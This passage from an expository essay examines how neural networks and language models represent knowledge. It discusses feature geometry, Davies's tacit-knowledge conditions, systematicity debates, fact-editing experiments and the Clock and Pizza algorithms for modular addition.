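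They also trained restricted dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model. In the mildest version, each entry had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These dictionaries scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for a normal one, and did as well at targeted edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other beliefs about Paris. But they still had plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in a space of over 2,000 dimensions rarely reach 0.1. Dictionaries with frozen directions did clearly worse, scoring 0.57–0.62 on the editing test against 0.72–0.74. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict" against the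 method.

### Circles and onions

Some features seem to need more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a cluster of dictionary entries for GPT-2 arranges the names of the weekdays in a cycle. A circle is the natural shape for weekdays. A single direction would have to put Monday at one end and Sunday at the other, although they are neighbours. With two dimensions, day *d* can sit at

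$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\; \sin \tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

and "three days later" is a turn through three sevenths of the circle, whatever the starting day.

Whether this work is evidence for non-linear encoding, as Sutter and colleagues take it to be, depends on the version of the linear hypothesis. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the work is consistent with their own definition. It conflicts with the stricter version, assumed by sparse autoencoders, in which every feature has one direction and a strength that runs from absent to fully present.

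Circles may also explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Three entries 120 degrees apart can reach every point on a circle, using at most two at a time, and this stays true if all three are rotated by the same angle. Different runs could therefore settle on different angles, with none more correct than the others. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue on similar geometric grounds that disagreement between seeds is to be expected.

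Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a code that does not fit into linear subspaces. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. These networks read one item at a time and keep what they need in a single vector. The smallest networks marked an item's position by the size of its contribution to the vector, much as decimal digits do in a number. The digits 3, 5 and 2 fit into the single number 0.352, but multiplying that number by a weight only rescales it and cannot isolate the 5. The 3 has to be identified and subtracted first. Csordás and colleagues call these codes onions because each layer must be removed before the next can be read. Their larger networks used linear codes instead, so networks may use onions when space is short. Large language models keep a separate vector for every token, so they have less need to compress a whole sequence into one.

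Onion representations are a good reason not to rule out non-linear codes in advance. But searching for such codes with no limit on the functions allowed is risky, because a flexible enough function can map a network's activations onto almost any procedure.

### Several formats at once

Researchers have so far found a few meaningful individual units, many directions, some circular representations and at least one onion-like representation. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should not expect all representations to take the same form. A language has words that refer to objects, sentences that can be true, and separate devices for marking a question or a command, and a network may also use several formats. It may also hold some content in its weights, which persist between runs, and other content in its activations, which are specific to each run.

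Mallory distinguishes three formats by how the vehicles relate to what they represent. In a nominal format the relation is arbitrary, as when a model's vocabulary gives each token a number and neighbouring numbers mean nothing. In an analogue format the vehicles mirror some structure in the world, as the height of mercury mirrors temperature. The format is structural only if the system also computes with the relations between the vehicles. Attention does this in a transformer, because it compares vectors by their dot products and so makes their closeness available to later steps. A recurrent network that compresses everything into one vector has no such operation. Mallory originally required each vehicle to stand for a different thing, but dropped the condition after Corey Maley objected that it rules out redundancy. The change was sensible, because networks often keep several copies of the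 same information. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani depart further from familiar categories. On their account, some internal formats have no counterpart among pictures, sentences or other external representations.

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that human language depends on "supralinear" formats and that the transformer supports linear ones at best. A linear format is one like a string, in which items follow one another, rather than a richer one like a tree. The term does not refer here to directions in activation space. In "The keys to the cabinet", a tree puts "to the cabinet" inside a larger phrase headed by "keys", which is why the verb has to be "are". A string can describe that tree, for example with brackets, without being a tree itself. So Klein can accept, as Sprevak and Fallon report he does, that language models represent complex linguistic and causal structures,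 while holding that the models' own formats are remarkably simple compared with ours.

The transformer that learned to trace variables through short programs is some evidence against this, because a system that can store addresses can build a tree by having each item point to its parent. But Klein, in *Transformers and the Format of Thought*, defines a format by the operations and guarantees a system supports, and a learned habit of following addresses is not a guarantee. A programming language with built-in trees ensures that every tree is well formed, while a transformer that has learned to imitate one may succeed on most inputs but match a verb to the wrong noun in a sentence with enough nested phrases.

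## Rules that are written down, rules that are built in, and rules merely obeyed

A transformer that usually matches verbs to the right nouns behaves as if it followed a rule of grammar, and so does a program that a linguist has typed the rule into. The philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three grades of knowledge that a system can have of a rule, and Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies them to language models.

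### One classifier and two rules

Davies's weakest grade is conformity, which requires only that a system's answers match the rule. Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs without a mistake, and every cat in them has pointy ears and slitted pupils, while every dog has floppy ears and round pupils. The network conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean "cat" and floppy ears mean "dog". It also conforms to the matching rule about pupils, even if its units have never responded to a pupil.

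A photograph of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but such a test only excludes alternatives that somebody has thought of. Budding describes a 2019 case in which Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a successful image classifier and found that it recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in the training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the network scored well despite relying on the watermark.

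The strongest grade is explicit knowledge, where the system stores the rule as a statement and retrieves it to get from input to output. Expert systems such as Cyc work like this, and someone with access to the database can read the rule.

Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between having the rule written down and merely obeying it. The rule is not stated anywhere in the system, but one internal structure causes all the behaviour that the rule covers. In the classifier, this could be a state that responds to pointy ears and through which every "cat" answer passes. Changing that state should change the answers for all the cats. A network that had memorised the photographs one by one could give the same answer for every picture, but changing one memory would affect only one photograph.

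This gives Davies a reply to an old objection. Noam Chomsky explained people's ability to speak by their tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that they cannot state. W. V. Quine asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which of the many sets of rules that fit a speaker's sentences actually guides the speaker. On Davies's account, the answer depends on what inside the speaker causes the sentences. Experimenters can rearrange a network to check its internal causes, though nobody can do the same to a speaker's brain.

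### Past tenses without a rule

The dispute over rules in networks began with English verbs. *On learning the past tenses of English verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) describes a view on which the rules of language are explicit propositions in the mind, and speakers cannot report them only because they are held in a specialised subsystem that speakers cannot access. Rumelhart and McClelland's own model contained no rules. It had units for short runs of sounds in a verb's stem, units for runs of sounds in the past tense, and adjustable weights connecting the two.

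According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the network was trained on past tenses, first with a set containing many irregular verbs and then with 460 verbs, most of them regular. It learned the 460 in about 200 rounds and did fairly well on verbs outside the training set. It also picked up patterns among irregular verbs, such as "send" and "sent" alongside "build" and "built". When the regular verbs were added, it began to produce forms like "broked", which further training corrected. The many regular verbs had strengthened the weights that lead to "-ed", and those weights affected "break" as well. Children make the same mistake, so the mistake alone does not show that they have just learned the rule and are applying it too widely.

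Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the model did badly on some new regular verbs. Someone who knows the rule can add "-ed" to any stem, however strange it sounds, whereas the network relied on a stem's resemblance to verbs it had already learned. McClelland and Patterson later used the same contrast to argue for networks. A rule that takes any verb stem should work regardless of the verb's sound or meaning, and children should acquire it suddenly. They report that children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and that its use depends on both sound and meaning. McClelland had helped build the original model, so this is a partisan reading of the evidence. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, although researchers had by then moved towards studying the statistics of language.

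The network shows that "broked" is not good evidence for an explicit rule, but the network may still have had tacit knowledge of a rule. Nobody in this exchange tested whether a single internal structure produced all the regular forms.

### Jerry loves Paul

Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a more general objection in 1988. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry", an example of a property of language and thought they called systematicity. This is easy to explain if the mind stores structured expressions made of symbols and operates on their parts, since the two sentences have the same parts, combined in the same way. In a network that associates whole patterns with one another, nothing prevents training from producing one ability without the other.

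This led to a dilemma. If networks don't capture systematicity, they are poor models of thought. If they do, they merely implement a system of symbols in different hardware, and the explanation comes from the symbols.

Paul Smolensky's tensor products show how a network could store such structure. Give each person and each role a vector, such as (1, 0) for Jerry, (0, 1) for Paul, (1, 0) for the one who loves and (0, 1) for the one who is loved. Pair a person with a role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a small grid, and add the two grids:

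$$\text{Jerry loves Paul} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{Paul loves Jerry} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either grid by the vector for the role of the one who loves gives the vector for the person in that role. The first grid gives (1, 0), which is Jerry, and the second gives (0, 1), which is Paul. A network that can store and read one grid can do the same with the other, and the four numbers in each grid could be the activations of four ordinary units.

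A defender of the dilemma would answer either that these grids are really symbols or that a trained network need not use them. Niklasson and van Gelder (1994) claimed in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?* that some networks escape the dilemma because they are sensitive to structure without implementing a classical architecture.

Researchers can now check trained models for the relevant ability by restricting the training data, for instance by using a word only as a subject, and then testing the model on sentences where the word is an object. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar structures. But in a 2022 study by Yao and Koller, transformers failed almost completely on structures missing from the training data, such as more deeply nested phrases. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher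 Manning and Christopher Potts found that superficial features of the required answers caused part of this failure. Performance improved considerably once they removed these features without changing the meaning.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, each with its own rules, so that it had to work out a new language from a few examples. On new instructions it was as accurate as people, and it made some of the same mistakes. But Millière and Buckner report that critics found that it failed on trivial variations, that its performance depended on which label went with which meaning, and that it could not handle more repetitions than its training languages had contained.

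Evidence from inside the models is more favourable to networks. Feng and Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models link people and objects to their attributes by adding a shared "binding ID" vector to both. This method somewhat resembles Smolensky's pairing of people with roles.

The first horn of the dilemma has therefore become hard to defend as a claim about what networks can do. It can still be defended as a demand for a guarantee, because any system of symbols that can store "Jerry loves Paul" can also store "Paul loves Jerry", while a transformer has to learn this ability and may learn it imperfectly. How much that matters depends on whether people have such a guarantee, and their errors suggest that their performance, at least, is not perfectly systematic. The second horn is also less damaging here than it was in a dispute about the mind, because if a network has learned to implement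 a system of symbols, that helps anyone who wants to write its procedure down.

### Below the level of concepts, and without separate beliefs

Smolensky thought that an exact description of a network has to refer to units that stand for things finer than our concepts, and that a rule in familiar concepts is at best a good approximation. On this view, networks do something different from running a symbolic program on new hardware. "Add '-ed'" describes most of what the past-tense network does, but explaining why it produced "broked" at one point in training and "broke" later requires the weights from particular sequences of sounds. Smolensky compared the two levels of description to classical and quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics works well for building bridges, although it is not exactly true.

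In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a more radical conclusion from distributed storage. (Ramsey later argued that many supposed representations are only relays.) Their argument started from how people ordinarily explain action. Suppose a woman believes both that it will rain and that an umbrella makes a good walking stick. She might take her umbrella because of the first belief and not the second. This explanation makes sense only if beliefs are, in the phrase quoted in Frances Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that cause behaviour.

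Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge whether sixteen simple propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. They then trained a second network on the same sixteen plus one more. The weights of the two networks differed throughout, and no particular part of the second network stored the extra proposition. Each weight helped to store all the propositions, so it seemed to make no sense to ask whether one stored proposition rather than another had caused an answer. As Stich later described the claim, certain network models of belief are incompatible with the common-sense conception. If human memory works that way, people do not have beliefs as common sense understands them.

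The argument is weakest where it infers from shared weights that propositions are not separate causes. BERT's encoding of grammatical number is also spread across many units, yet experimenters could erase it and impair the model's choice of verb. Even if a proposition has no weights of its own, it might still correspond to a distinct direction in the activations. Experiments are needed to find out whether individual facts can be changed separately in this way.

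### Davies's three conditions

Davies also considered networks in 1990. He set three conditions for saying that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding illustrates these conditions with a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin".

Semantic description requires inputs and outputs that can be grouped by meaning. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" belong together because both can be completed with the same fact. Language models meet this condition easily, since their inputs and outputs are words.

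Causal systematicity requires a single component to take part in all the steps that follow the same pattern. For example, one component must take part in every step from an Eiffel Tower sentence to "Paris", and another in every step from a Brandenburg Gate sentence to "Berlin". These components need not represent anything, so a system could have tacit knowledge of a rule without internally representing what the rule is about.

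Syntactic structure, which here has nothing to do with grammar, concerns how a sentence reaches the right component. All the inputs in a group must share a physical property that determines how the network processes them, just as a postcode determines which bin a letter is sorted into.

Davies thought networks with distributed codes would fail this last condition. The word "coffee" produces one pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If all the inputs about coffee have no pattern in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same component, so causal systematicity fails too.

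Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together. Suppose two sentences about the Eiffel Tower produce the vectors (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4), and a sentence about the Brandenburg Gate produces (0.2, 0.8). The two tower vectors have no number in common. But a unit in the next layer that has weights 1 and −1 and replaces negative sums with zero has activations of 0.7 and 0.3 for the tower sentences and 0 for the gate sentence. The tower sentences now share the property of activating this unit, and later layers can respond to it.

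The example shows that nearby vectors can play the role for which Davies required identical ones, but not that they always will, because a unit with other weights could respond differently to the two tower sentences. Budding argues that closeness steers similar inputs along similar routes, but admits that this is difficult to confirm directly. She also credits the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first vector before attention adds any context. "Coffee" therefore starts as the same vector in both phrases, and Davies's problem arises in later layers, or between different words with the same meaning.

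### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding relies on a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues as evidence that language models are causally systematic. They tried to find where a model stores a fact and then overwrite it. To locate the fact, they disrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which brought the answer back. The important activations were in the middle layers, in the blocks of ordinary units that follow each attention step.

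They treated such a block as a memory that takes in one vector, the key, and returns another, the value. When the model reaches the word "Tower", the key *k* identifies the tower and the value *v* = *Wk* carries facts about it, where *W* is a grid of weights. To insert a new fact, the experimenter works out a value *v\** that would lead to "Rome" and changes the weights. Leaving out a correction that the method makes for how keys usually vary, the change is

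$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

The old key *k* now gives exactly *v\**. The output for any other key *q* changes by (*k* · *q*)/(*k* · *k*) times as much as the output for *k* did, so a key perpendicular to *k* gives the same output as before.

Meng and colleagues measured whether the edit carried over to paraphrases and whether it left unrelated facts unchanged. Both scores were high but not perfect. Budding concludes that the block works as a kind of common cause for sentences about the tower's location, which would be preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

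Success on paraphrases is weaker evidence than it seems when the paraphrases begin with the same words. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at "Tower" depends only on the words up to that point. It is identical in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", and the edit applies fully to both. In such cases the model meets even Davies's strict version of syntactic structure. Paraphrases that put other words before the name are a better test. The same key also occurs in "The Eiffel Tower was completed in", so the new value has to change the city without changing the completion date.

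A successful edit may not show where the fact was stored. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits at the place the tracing method had picked out. An edit could change the answer at some point on the way to the output, wherever the fact was stored. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers or stored redundantly. Hase's result also weakens the inference to a common cause, because a new value can override the old answer without replacing whatever produced it.

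The method handles implied facts less well than paraphrases. In one of Budding's illustrations, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin generates text in which a walker passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, but the algebra gives no reason to expect this in general. A question such as "Which famous towers are in Rome?" doesn't contain the edited key, so the edit should not change the answer. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that combine several facts. If an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. The models recalled the edited facts well but failed on most of the combined questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues reported similar failures that year, and found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods they tried.

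Repeated edits also interfere with each other. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeatedly edited models lost earlier edits and other abilities, gradually at first and then abruptly. This fits the formula, since every edit slightly changes the output for all keys that are not perpendicular to the edited one. The interference also partly supports Ramsey, Stich and Garon, because the facts in these models are separate enough for researchers to change one at a time but not to change thousands safely.

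The failure on implied facts is stronger evidence against belief than against tacit knowledge. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that a state of tacit knowledge usually serves one kind of task, such as forming sentences, while a belief is available for many. A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would look for it on a map of Rome and leave it out of a trip to Paris. Davies's conditions require only that a stated group of inputs have a single common cause. A model can meet them for questions that name the tower and concern its location without having anything like the belief.

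These experiments all used models that are now several years old. Larger models may store facts differently, so results on GPT-J, one of the models that Meng and colleagues edited, can't settle how current ones do.

### Skill that outruns its rules

Tacit knowledge, in an older sense, is a skill that a person has but cannot put into words. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells the example Michael Polanyi used to introduce it in 1966. People can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but usually cannot say how. A police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines helps a witness convey a face, but only because the witness can already match each drawing to the face they remember. Polanyi concluded that "we can know more than we can tell". He also observed that pianists falter when they concentrate on what their fingers are doing, so trying to spell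 out some skills can impair them.

Hubert Dreyfus, for decades the best-known philosophical critic of AI, used a similar idea to criticize programs built from rules. He and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner changes gear at a fixed speed because an instructor said to, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation without consulting a rule. On their account, experts drop the beginner's rules rather than follow them unconsciously. Dreyfus also argued that rules alone are not enough, because deciding whether a rule applies to a new situation takes judgement, and a second rule for making that decision would raise the same problem.

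Dreyfus gives a good argument against the claim that experts must be following stored instructions, but it does not show that nobody could describe what experts do. A driver's report differs from an engineer's analysis of the driver. Polanyi's witness cannot say how they recognise a face, but a psychologist might one day be able to. Neural networks support Dreyfus's argument, since they acquire skills without explicit rules, but whether their procedures can be stated remains open.

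The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought that problem-solving, at least, needs no tacit knowledge, only a test that recognises a solution, a way of generating candidates, and rules of thumb that somebody can state to guide the search. Chuma and colleagues point to systems such as AlphaProof, in which a learned network proposes steps in a mathematical proof and a separate program checks them. These systems support Simon's claim about tests and generators but not his claim about rules of thumb, because their search is guided by learned weights that nobody has managed to put into words.

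The claim that nobody has managed to state a procedure is much weaker than the claim that nobody could. Chuma and colleagues distinguish knowledge that a new question would bring out from knowledge that is destroyed by being stated. Their example of the second kind is a computer memory in which records can compete for the same address. If the system repairs every collision, it can produce an exact report of how it got from one record to another, but it has no ranking of the possible paths. If it tolerates collisions, a ranking emerges, but the exact report is no longer available. Two of the four researchers work for the company that sells the hardware, and the result concerns a memory built in this particular way. Ordinary neural networks don't seem to share the pianist's problem, since researchers can copy every activation during a run without changing the output.

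A network's procedure might still be impossible to state because the statement would be too long to follow, or because no existing words name what the network responds to. Budding allows for causal structures that cannot be described in meaningful terms even in principle. She adds that this depends partly on the vocabulary, since technical terms may describe what everyday words cannot. In a small example, linear probes could read the Othello model's board only after researchers replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours".

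## Working out a learned procedure and writing it down

In at least one case, researchers have stated a learned procedure as a formula and checked it against nearly every part of the network. The task was addition modulo a prime, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by the prime. Hours on a clock work the same way, with 12 in place of the prime, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

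Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too, which it could not have done by only storing answers. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

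### Adding by rotation

The network treats each number as a rotation. If a step of one is a turn through an angle *w*, then the number *a* is a turn through *wa*, and *a* + *b* is a turn through *w*(*a* + *b*). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains the method as composing rotations. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* a score and picks the highest:

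$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{360^\circ \times k}{P}$$

Here *P* is the prime, each *k* is a whole number called a frequency, and each α is a positive weight. When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or *P*, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1, its maximum.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5, with a single *w* of 72 degrees, the candidate *c* = 2 is 5 steps from 7, or 360 degrees, and scores 1. Candidates 1 and 3 are each one step from a full turn and score 0.31. Candidates 0 and 4 are each two steps from a full turn and score −0.81.

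The network has to get there from 3 and 4 without having 7. It turns 3 into the point on the circle at 216 degrees, (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 into the point at 288 degrees, (0.31, −0.95). Two identities from school trigonometry combine them:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

The result is (−0.81, 0.59), the point for 2, at 144 degrees. Each candidate's score is the dot product of this point with the candidate's point.

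With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from its neighbours. At *k* = 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 is next to the correct answer, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full circle, and it scores 0.998 against the correct answer's 1. At *k* = 35, the same candidate is almost opposite the correct answer and scores −0.99. Summed over the five frequencies that the network uses, weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 and this candidate scores 1.4.

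### The evidence for the formula

Nanda and colleagues looked for the formula at both ends of the network. The first step turns each number into a list of 128 values. Describing arbitrary lists could take all 56 possible frequencies, but only six had any real strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the other end, weights connect 512 units to the 113 answers. If the formula is right, these weights need only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Approximating the weights with those ten directions left a remainder less than 0.55% the size of the original weights.

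The activations also fitted the formula. Readings along the ten directions should be proportional to the cosine or sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), and that relationship explained 93% to 98% of their variation. Of the 512 units, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. The whole formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

The researchers then replaced the activations of those 433 units with values calculated from simple waves, which left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by 3%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions worse overall. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the units' activations, the network did worse than a uniform guess.

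So the statement is short enough to follow, and it predicts what the network does with new sums and what happens when someone alters the network. It also explained the jump in performance. The researchers deleted the five frequencies from partly trained versions of the network and tested them on sums from the training set. The deletion did little harm in the first 1,400 passes and increasing harm over the next 8,000, although accuracy on unseen sums had not yet moved. The network was already building the rotation procedure, but its memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy jumped only after the training rule, which penalised large weights, had gradually removed those answers.

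*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the work to related tasks, calls the procedure "completely understandable". One step does need more explanation. The trigonometric identities multiply one cosine by another, but a network's units only add up weighted inputs and clip the result. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a construction that gets round this. Each unit adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, each with its own random shift φ, and clips the sum at zero. Its weight to the answer *c* is a third wave, so it contributes

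$$\max\big(0,\; \cos(wa+\phi_1) + \cos(wb+\phi_2)\big) \times \cos(wc+\phi_1+\phi_2)$$

A single unit of this kind predicts the sum poorly. But averaged over all possible shifts, the expression equals about 0.135 × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is the formula again. The errors of individual units cancel, and the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The multiplication is therefore spread across all the units and can't be found by looking for a single unit that performs it.

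Training apparently reaches this arrangement from the units' random starting weights, which, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), determine which frequency each unit ends up with.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different procedure. They named the rotation method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

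The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the numbers are at 216 and 288 degrees, so the midpoint is at 252 degrees. For 1 + 1 it is at 72 degrees. For 0 + 2 it is also at 72 degrees but closer to the centre. All three sums equal 2, and all three midpoints are on one straight line through the centre, since 252 degrees is directly opposite 72. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices contains it. This takes absolute values, which clipping units supply easily, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*). The resulting scores have an extra factor, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre:

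$$\text{score}(c) = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

| Candidate *c* | Clock, 3 + 4 or 0 + 2 | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.65 | −0.25 |

Both methods output 2, but the Pizza method favours it by a smaller margin when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that its position gives the network little information about which line it is on.

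Zhong and colleagues tested this on a transformer whose attention they had fixed to weigh all tokens equally. When they deleted all but one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, and the Clock formula 75%. Accuracy fell to 33%, with failures at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the extra factor predicts. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. An ordinary transformer with adjustable attention showed no such dependence on the difference and got every sum right with three circles.

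The two formulas share a cosine, so each will partly fit a network that follows the other. A researcher who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it because it explained 75% of the variation. The same could happen in other studies of this kind.

Which method a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting that ran from uniform attention to ordinary attention, and as it increased, the learned method changed rather abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks changed at a higher setting. Some networks appeared to mix the two methods, but most fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and the researchers left their procedures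 for later study.

### Attempts to unify the procedures

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and simpler networks without attention all follow one template. The template resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

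The network does an approximate version of this. A unit with one frequency is active for a block of numbers that are neighbours once the circle has been reordered in the right way. Units with different frequencies pick out different blocks, and the right answer is the one number that belongs to all of them. If this account is right, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in all three kinds of network. With a modulus of 66, which has divisors other than 1 and itself, the networks also tended to use frequencies for which each block is exactly the set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by one of those divisors. The researchers could not explain why networks with one hidden layer and no trainable first step use every available frequency when the others use only a handful.

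Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that there are two procedures. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock network and examined the inputs to its layer of clipping units, one frequency at a time. These inputs formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units' shifts had nearly the same distribution in both designs. By their measure, the two distributions were about 0.02 apart, while each was 0.10 to 0.12 from the distribution for networks with no attention. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

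Their result is compatible with much of what Nanda and colleagues measured, because the two groups looked at different stages. Before clipping, a unit's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, which matches the midpoint description. After clipping, its activation includes products of the two waves, as the averaging argument above requires. It is harder to accept without qualification that the procedures are identical, since the two networks behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues cut them down to a few circles. The procedures may share their first steps and differ in how evenly the later ones work.

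A more general template also supports fewer predictions. McCracken and colleagues compare theirs to a graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. According to their template, the network narrows down the answer by overlapping blocks, but predicting which sums the Pizza network would get wrong with one circle requires the formula with the extra factor.

The rotation procedure also appears outside the original task. In *Assign and Add*, a 2026 study of a network trained on a compositional arithmetic task, the inputs to one unit match the theoretical wave almost perfectly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) finds one frequency per unit in a generalised version of the original task, where each input is a list of remainders.

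Earlier analyses found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used all the frequencies at once, which suggested a less intelligible method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Modulo 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 1 = 2⁰, 2 = 2¹, 4 = 2² and 3 = 2³. Multiplying 3 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5, taking the remainder after dividing by 4, which is 1, and reading off 2¹ = 2. This is correct, since 12 leaves 2 when divided by 5. The network that multiplied modulo 113 also used only a few frequencies when measured in waves over the corresponding exponents, and its procedure was addition on a circle. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the procedure had looked complicated because it was described in the wrong terms.

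### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text, along with many other skills. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues investigated how Llama 3 8B and several other models answer short arithmetic problems. Using patching experiments, they identified about 1.5% of the units in each later layer as important to the answers. Most of these units responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the probability of a matching set of answers. For example, one unit might respond when the answer falls in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit.

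Suppose the problem is 47 + 38. One unit gives a point to every answer from 80 to 99, another to every answer from 70 to 89, and a third to every answer that ends in 5. The answers 75, 84 and 95 get two points each, and only 85 gets three, because it fits all three patterns. The correct answer wins even though none of the units adds 47 and 38.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted the units into types of heuristic and then disabled those whose patterns matched a given problem. This damaged the model's answers to that problem more than disabling the same number of other units. They concluded that the model uses neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. Their labels describe when a unit is active, but not how earlier layers produce that activity from the two numbers.

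In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three language models, GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, use trigonometry to add numbers below 100. The activations for a number fitted a helix, which combines circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers with a component that increases linearly. When the researchers replaced a model's activations with values calculated from the helix, the replacements kept much of the original activations' effect on the answer. They proposed that the models combine the helix for *a* and the helix for *b* into one for *a* + *b*, as the Clock does. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other two models.

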